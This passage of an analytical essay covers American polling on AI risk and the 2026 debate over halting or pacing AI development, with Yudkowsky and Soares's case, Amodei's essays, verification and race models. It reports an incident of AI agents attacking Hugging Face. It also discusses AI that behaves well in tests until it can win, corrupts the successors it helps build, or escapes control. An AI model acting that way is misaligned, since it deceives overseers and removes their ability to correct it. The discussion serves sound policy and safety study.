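| The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% (high risk) | not reported |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% (adds moderate) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (adds somewhat) |
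| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Concern about AI dominating humans | 41% (extremely or very concerned) | 69% (adds somewhat) |

Between 33 and 41 per cent of respondents chose the strongest answer, although the polls asked different questions. In the three polls that report a milder answer, another 26 to 35 per cent of Americans chose it, and headlines about a frightened majority depend on including them. Verasight's scale also makes concern easier to express, because it offers three degrees of concern and only one answer for no concern.

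Surveys find much less concern about AI when they ask people to rank it against other political issues than when they ask about it separately. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and about 2 per cent did both. "Don't care" overstates this result. A voter with two choices may pick prices and health care because they matter this month, or because politicians seem able to do something about them. A truck driver who brought up *Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him about AI said there was nothing he could do to control it.

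### Stop, slow down or carry on

Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue unabated. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over unabated development apparently prefer a slowdown when that is an option. CBS likewise found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

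The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. This is well above Politico's figure. The sponsor's interest is a reason for caution, and the condition about safety probably also made a pause easier to support. A majority also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway, so many Americans believe the crossing is inevitable even though they want to delay it.

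### What has changed, and what the 2026 incidents did

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38 to 52 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, although Pew titled its chart *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The share has hardly changed since, while AI systems have improved greatly.

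Some more specific worries have kept growing. The share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Concern about extinction also rose for a time. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports that late in 2024, YouGov found 36 per cent of 1,110 adults concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was higher when YouGov repeated the question during 2025.

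In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but a three-point rise could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. In Quinnipiac's late September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, almost the same result as in March.

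General attitudes, then, barely moved. Reports on the autumn polls about extinction give no earlier figure for the same wording, so nobody can tell from them whether the incidents made people more afraid of it. Two polls on the speed of AI development don't establish a trend either, because they differ in how many respondents could have been unsure. In February, 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 16 per cent were not sure. In October, 64 per cent told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was developing too fast, but the other answers leave almost no room for unsure respondents.

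### The public, the users and the experts

Elon University, in North Carolina, asked several hundred experts how AI would affect human abilities by 2035, then put the same questions to 1,005 adults in July 2025. Elon University's *Poll* reports that the public was considerably more negative than the experts about the effects on curiosity, creative thinking, decision-making and people's ability to reflect on their own thinking. The public was also more likely to answer "don't know". The comparison does not establish that experts are less worried about catastrophe, because the questions leave out extinction and experts who reply to a canvass are not a random sample of their field.

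People who are more familiar with AI tend to have a better overall opinion of it. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. But in YouGov's late-2024 poll, people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were more likely than the average adult to be concerned about extinction, by 49 per cent to 36. Such claims of knowledge may not be reliable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a test in which people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49 per cent right, compared with 48 per cent for everyone, although 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics.

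### Do stories of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument, often made by critics, that catastrophe stories draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasized its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not lower concern about immediate ones, such as bias and misinformation. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they had read.

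This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Concern about present harms started high, so it had room to fall. Hoes also had no obvious wish to defend the catastrophe story. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to her calling it "sci-fi doom" and takes the phrase as a sign that any bias she had was against that story. The experiments do not settle whether catastrophe stories crowd out other subjects over months in a newspaper or a parliament, where space and time are limited.

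Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Several of them work for organizations that try to mobilize the public on AI, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake in the answer. Their view is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can raise concern without getting anyone to write to a politician.

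### Human control or AI guidance

No published survey appears to have asked people to choose between keeping humans in control on the way to superintelligence and letting AI guide the transition. Answers to the closest questions suggest strong support for human control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. However, the question did not present any trade-off or specify which humans should be in control. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

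The Rutgers researchers asked 5,154 adults in July 2026 about the use of AI in particular decisions. The respondents were volunteers, weighted to match the population, which is a weaker method than random recruitment. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would accept AI as an assistant, but still a minority, with 34 per cent accepting it for hiring and 26 per cent for parole. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no use of AI at all. People can still check AI's advice on decisions like these, but they might lose that ability on the way to superintelligence.

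## The case for human control: stopping or slowing AI development

Most Americans want AI to stay under human control, but the people who campaign for this disagree about what it requires. Some want governments to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. Others, including the heads of several AI companies, want development to continue at a pace that people can supervise. Both camps think people could lose control if the companies carry on as they are. They disagree about how much anyone can learn about a dangerous system by building weaker ones, and about whether rivals would use a halt to get ahead.

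### Six premises for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2007 counted himself among those who expect an intelligence explosion, made the fullest popular case for a halt with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they defend the claim in the title for any superintelligence that somebody builds with methods and knowledge like today's. Their argument has six premises:

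1. Humans dominate other animals because they are better at predicting the world and steering it where they want. Machines can become far better than humans at both.
2. Engineers grow AI systems and do not design them in detail. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims off those numbers.
3. Training for success on hard tasks produces systems that pursue goals persistently, but these will not be the goals the trainers had in mind.
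4. A superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people and would have reasons to get rid of them.
5. If it came to a conflict, the superintelligence would win.
6. People get one attempt. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on a system that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors on a single criterion, leaving descendants. It gave them a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy. Their descendants now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy, and they use contraception. Aims that had helped people leave descendants no longer did so reliably once people could change their surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's aims to diverge from its training criterion in the same way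 if its powers grow beyond anything it encountered in training.

The fourth premise requires no more malice than Turry had in Urban's story. The authors add that people might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. They base the fifth premise on a comparison with chess, where a weak player can be sure of losing to the best program without being able to say which moves will beat them.

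Few researchers dispute the second premise, and the fifth is hard to deny if the gap in ability is as large as the word "superintelligence" implies. The third and fourth are the most contested. The analogy with evolution shows that training can produce aims that nobody would have predicted. But unlike natural selection, AI developers can to some extent inspect their systems, correct them partway through training and explain to them what they want.

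Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised a different objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks arguments like this one contain a hidden assumption that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He says the models his company studies behave more like a mixture of human-like characters picked up from human writing. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he and others argued for single-mindedness at length rather than assuming it. They could add that the argument works without it, because a superintelligence with a hundred goals is as dangerous as one with a single goal if none of those goals requires people to be alive and free.

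The case for a halt does not require Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about their conclusion. A reader who gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should put the chance that all six hold at about 26 per cent, which is a higher risk than most people would accept on a flight.

They propose a treaty that would put every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring. Because nobody knows how many chips are safe to leave unmonitored, they would set the limit low, at about eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they want the countries that sign to be ready to destroy any data centre that violates the treaty, even at the risk of war. Humanity could use the time to make people smarter, one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed,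 in the hope that smarter people could solve the alignment problem.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which people can sign without accepting all six premises. Its one sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatories in its newsletter and called them a bipartisan coalition. They include Hinton and Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

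The signatories place the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do. But a drug company can test its product on a few volunteers, so that any harm stays small, and nobody can test a superintelligence that way. The scientific consensus would have to rest on theory and on experience with weaker systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider insufficient evidence. The statement also does not specify where weaker systems end and superintelligence begins, who would measure the consensus, or who would enforce the prohibition. This vagueness probably helped to unite people who agree on little else, but a legislature could not pass the statement as it stands.

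### Slowing down without stopping

During 2026 Amodei moved towards this camp without joining it. In January he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thought the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. Yet he considered stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because other companies would soon replace any that stopped, and authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found his remedies more worth reading than his warnings. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wanted developers to train each model on a "constitution", a document of values and principles, to monitor models constantly and to publish what they find. He wanted legislators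 to begin with a transparency law.

By June, Anthropic was saying the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes the company as cautioning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and called it the most important open letter in years. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back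 an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, so that the tools would exist before anyone had to decide whether to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

Even this limited request divided the industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, attacked rival laboratories for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed it.

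In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

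He was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
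- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

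Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei is very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Evaluators invited by a company can still reveal broken promises that outsiders could not otherwise learn about, but they cannot force the company to keep its promises.

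### The September paper on automated AI research

Two weeks later, on 28 September, Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, published a more detailed argument for preparing to control the pace of AI development. They focus on an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, because developers can use an improved model almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

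They describe the self-improvement loop as AI systems enlarging the research workforce. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single company's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. With research fully automated, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also list what could slow the loop: good ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take months regardless of the number of researchers.

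If the loop does take off, they expect three kinds of danger. The first is that threats arrive faster than defences. AI may speed up attack and defence about equally in computer security, but not in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The second is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice that something is wrong, and a misaligned system could corrupt the successor it is helping to build. The third is that checks on power fail if someone can vastly out-think everyone else. A state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals, expecting this, might strike first.

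The proposals respond to these dangers. Governments should learn what is happening inside the companies, for example by requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and what incidents occur. They should prepare ways to constrain the process, including conditions for continuing, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and the means to pause particular work in a data centre. They should also write emergency plans and build safeguards against abuse of power early, since these take years to establish.

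The paper says policymakers "should consider" nearly all of these proposals, and it does not call for a slowdown now. This caution is understandable, since staff of rival companies signed the paper together with their critics. The paper also warns that the proposed powers, if badly designed, could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

### Wang's objection to a handover

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further on 22 November, the day after Musk had greeted the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did in the next year would matter greatly. He argued that AI could soon automate AI research, because that work is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, noted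 that nobody had yet checked the proof. Even if the proof holds, Wang's inference is weak, because he says in the same post that the remaining gaps are practical know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation (quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*), and AI research depends heavily on all three.

His argument about control does not depend on the proof. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and "equally hard" to imagine them controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He concludes that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

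Taken literally, Wang's second point supports a ban, because if nobody can control such a system, slower and more careful work towards it only postpones the loss of control. Wang does not call for a ban, but asks the industry to depart in meaningful ways from its "default path". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang wants the industry to look beyond safety and security and build technology that empowers people. The one concrete measure he mentions is Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

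Wang also accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. In a later post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". Karpf (2026) had made a similar point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks new technologies follow the money, and that regulation changes where the money goes. Both are right that the belief in inevitability is partly self-fulfilling. Each company cites the others' determination as its reason to continue, and each would have less reason if the others stopped. This does not prove that anyone can get them to stop.

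### Whether people can learn safety on the way

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

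Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. In the September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean a great many preventable deaths. Supporters of a halt can accept this and answer that those who die during a delay are few compared with everyone alive and everyone who might live later. The strength of this answer depends on how accurately they have estimated the danger from AI.

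That estimate depends mainly on what people can learn from the systems they already have. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

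Yudkowsky and Soares can use the bacteria example against Amodei. If lessons from the models of 2023 did not carry over to those of 2026, lessons from 2026 may not carry over to a superintelligence. Their more specific reason for doubt is that a system that understands it cannot yet win has a motive to behave well until it can, so a safe system and a dangerous one that is waiting would both behave well in tests. Amodei's best reply is that researchers can increasingly look inside a model and need not rely on its behaviour alone. That helps if the methods reliably detect hidden aims in systems more capable than the ones researchers developed them on, which nobody has yet shown.

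The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, stands between these positions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that people can learn to build superintelligence safely but thinks it will take many years, even if AI helps with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices can make the risk "very small". He is right about that passage, and Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement. But if we cannot tell whether the work will take two years or twenty, a plan that allows only two is riskier than one that allows more.

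### How much a speed limit would slow things down

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new leading model, submit to testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, its release or its use within the company. He wants the law to let states go further and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

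A new rule would require a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. This directly targets the time between generations of models. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which each AI builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, while still allowing companies to use AI in research in the everyday ways they have for years.

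Lifland and his colleagues estimated how much delay the rule would cause, generously assuming that it took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Their model's median result was a delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, and of three and a half to five months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued this throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would gain two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All the estimates are highly uncertain, but they would have to be far too low for any of these measures to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A longer wait might gain that much time, but companies and governments would be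 less willing to accept it.

Lifland therefore prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Ideally he would pause that research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

### Whether anyone could verify a halt

A rule against AI development does little if people can break it secretly. The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI development is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its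 successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

A full halt is easier to verify than a slowdown. Inspectors can count chips and find large power supplies, so they can check compliance with a rule that forbids big clusters outside monitored sites. To enforce a slowdown, they must judge whether a new model is "significantly" more capable and what its owner is using it for, which requires access to the company and its records. An American company might agree to this, but it is much harder to imagine a Chinese company admitting American inspectors, or the reverse.

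The advantage shrinks over time, however. Suppose that each year researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability. A system that needs 8,192 chips today would need only eight after ten years, and inspectors can't watch every group of eight chips. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw research on more efficient methods. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because it would forbid ideas. A halt on hardware alone might last some years, which would be useful if people used the time to work on safety, but it could not be permanent.

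The slower path faces the same difficulty, since cheaper methods also let more developers reach the frontier. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments start developing ways to verify an agreement before one exists. This is sensible under either plan and close to what the employees asked for in July.

### What rivals would do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that want to slow down but cannot risk doing it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet if both race, both end up worse off than if they had paused. Whether two governments face this dilemma depends on what they think is at stake.

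In a small invented model, winning the race is worth 1 to either side, losing it −1, and a pause by both 0. If one side races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance and hits both sides. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15 per cent, and if none occurs, each side is equally likely to win. What each side should do then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be.

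| Cost of a catastrophe | Best reply to a rival that pauses | Best reply to a rival that races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times the prize | Race | Race | Both race, though both would prefer a joint pause |
| 12 times the prize | Pause | Race | Both pause if each trusts the other |
| 20 times the prize | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In the middle row, racing against a rival that pauses brings 0.9 for the likely victory minus 1.2 for the possible catastrophe, or −0.3, which is worse than the 0 of a joint pause. Against a rival that races, pausing brings −2.1 and racing −1.8, so racing is better. Only the top row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, each side needs assurance that the other will pause, which verification can provide.

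The US government has talked as if it were in the top row. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter." The New Indian Express, which reports these remarks, also describes a more elaborate model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, such beliefs about the size of the prize leave the least room for agreement. The model also allows for unequal rivals, so it includes one more case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei has this case in mind, because Amodei asks America to slow down while also widening its lead.

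Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, protect models better against theft and stop "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would accept a slowdown only if China does not take the lead. Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules, and that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. Such a lead gives them time they can use to work on safety. Lifland objects that this time is nowhere near the many years he thinks the work requires. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

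The columnist adds that in the Leuven model the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, not when its chip supply falls. This finding needs some caution, because a country without enough chips cannot sprint, whatever it believes. Pressure may also backfire, since China's government may take a call for restraint as part of the contest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep America's "monopolistic hegemony". The Toda Peace Institute accepts Amodei's view of the danger but argues that governing it must involve countries outside a democratic coalition. It proposes a process in the UN General Assembly to work out verification, and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous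 systems. Such a body would have little power over the two countries that matter most unless both agreed to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no country can win a race to superintelligence, because it would kill everyone regardless of who built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, but pausing alone would not make it safe, because a rival could still build superintelligence. They therefore call for a treaty backed by force rather than unilateral restraint. Wang reached a related conclusion from the other side of the debate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, argues that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, much as nuclear powers deter one another. Such threats could hold back a race even if the states did not trust each other, but they could also start the war they are meant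 to prevent.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the race partly to a claim made in Washington that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins for good. This could be true if the takeoff is fast and the winner keeps control of its system. In a slow takeoff, a lead of some months gives no lasting advantage, and if nobody keeps control, it gives none at all. By the end of November the two governments had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and the White House had signed a voluntary accord on safety checks with the leading American companies. These small steps do not fit a pure race, though neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

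## The case for crossing with AI's help: assistant, guardian, partner or successor

Many people who want to slow AI down still expect AI systems to do some of the safety research. Others would give AI a much larger role: some would have a machine police the planet while people make up their minds, some would join human brains to computers, and a few think AI should inherit the future. These proposals all count as crossing "with AI", but they differ enormously in how much power people would give up.

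These roles differ greatly in who decides whether to deploy a new AI system that a company's existing one helped to build. At OpenAI, people still make that decision, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how much its researchers now rely on AI.

| Role of the AI | What it does about the new system | Who can overrule it | Can people take the power back? | Why supporters want it |
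|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Tests the system and gives advice | The people in charge | Yes, while they can still judge without it | People alone are too slow |
| Guardian | Blocks deployment if it sees a danger | Almost nobody | Only if the designers built in a way that works | People cannot police dangerous technology themselves |
| Partner | Thinks the question through as part of a person's mind | The person, if the human part still decides | Perhaps, by disconnecting | People keep up with AI by joining it |
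| Successor | Decides for itself | Nobody | No | AI is humanity's rightful heir |

### AI that helps to align AI

AI companies are already trying to build the assistant. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. For now, its agents write code, monitor experiments and solve technical problems, but do very little high-level planning. They also need supervision, since a human intervened at least once in over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

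The usual plan for using AI to align AI proceeds in stages. People first study a system weak enough to understand and satisfy themselves that it is honest. That system then helps them examine and train a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on up to superintelligence. This way nobody has to judge a superintelligence unaided, but an undetected fault in one system can pass to all the later ones.

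Suppose, for illustration, that each new system has a 95 per cent chance of being as trustworthy as the one before, and that nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the latest system is still as trustworthy as the first is then about 60 per cent after ten generations and 36 per cent after twenty. If the 5 per cent risk of failure instead halves with each generation, the chance never falls below about 90 per cent. The plan is therefore promising if AI systems get better at checking their successors faster than the successors get harder to check. OpenAI does not claim to know that they will. It admits that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

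Another difficulty is that a system able to do alignment research can probably also make AI more capable, because both jobs consist largely of designing experiments on models and interpreting the results. Fortune describes the resulting split, in which some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the process itself. The chain also has to start with a system that people can trust without relying on its help. Otherwise the plan is circular, like Good's proviso that the machine should tell people how to control it.

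### Advice for people who cannot keep up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want AI's help with much more than alignment. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human brains and institutions do not speed up. To illustrate, they imagine the century since 1925 happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

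They therefore want developers to build tools for better decisions, such as AI negotiators, before the rush begins. Rivals often fail to reach a deal because each would have to reveal a secret that weakens its position. Two AI delegates could exchange the secrets, report only the deal and forget the rest. AI could also check facts and arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with the AI model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. The result is encouraging, but such a system can presumably also talk people into false beliefs, and they count AI persuasion among the dangers.

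MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI forecasters. Such a system could earn trust on questions whose answers people can check later, and they suggest that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to check. That step is weak when the question is whether to deploy the next AI. Even if a forecaster had correctly predicted the effects of a thousand ordinary releases, none of those releases would have involved a system that could overpower its makers. And if the forecaster had a hidden interest in the answer, it would have had a strong reason to build up a good record first.

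MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't just align a superintelligence and leave everything else to it, because it would arrive too late for some problems. A small group might use less advanced AI to seize a country, and the superintelligence that came later would then work for them. Some bargains are also possible only before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power afterwards to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

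Leaders may also ignore good advice, or choose an AI adviser that flatters them. Politicians already pick human advisers partly for loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to work out early how an AI adviser should behave, for example whether it should help a politician pursue narrow self-interest. They also want many people to have access to such advice, because a small group with sole access would be hard to hold to account.

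### How small delegations add up

People can, at least in principle, dismiss an assistant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how they could lose that power without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable.

Their argument is that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse orders or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than votes or shopping choices to keep institutions serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can become more independent of them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government could end up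 in that position.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human planners and soldiers falls behind its rivals. People stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes it easier to delegate more. A government that tries to protect human jobs faces companies that use their AI profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Politicians still pass the laws, but they increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

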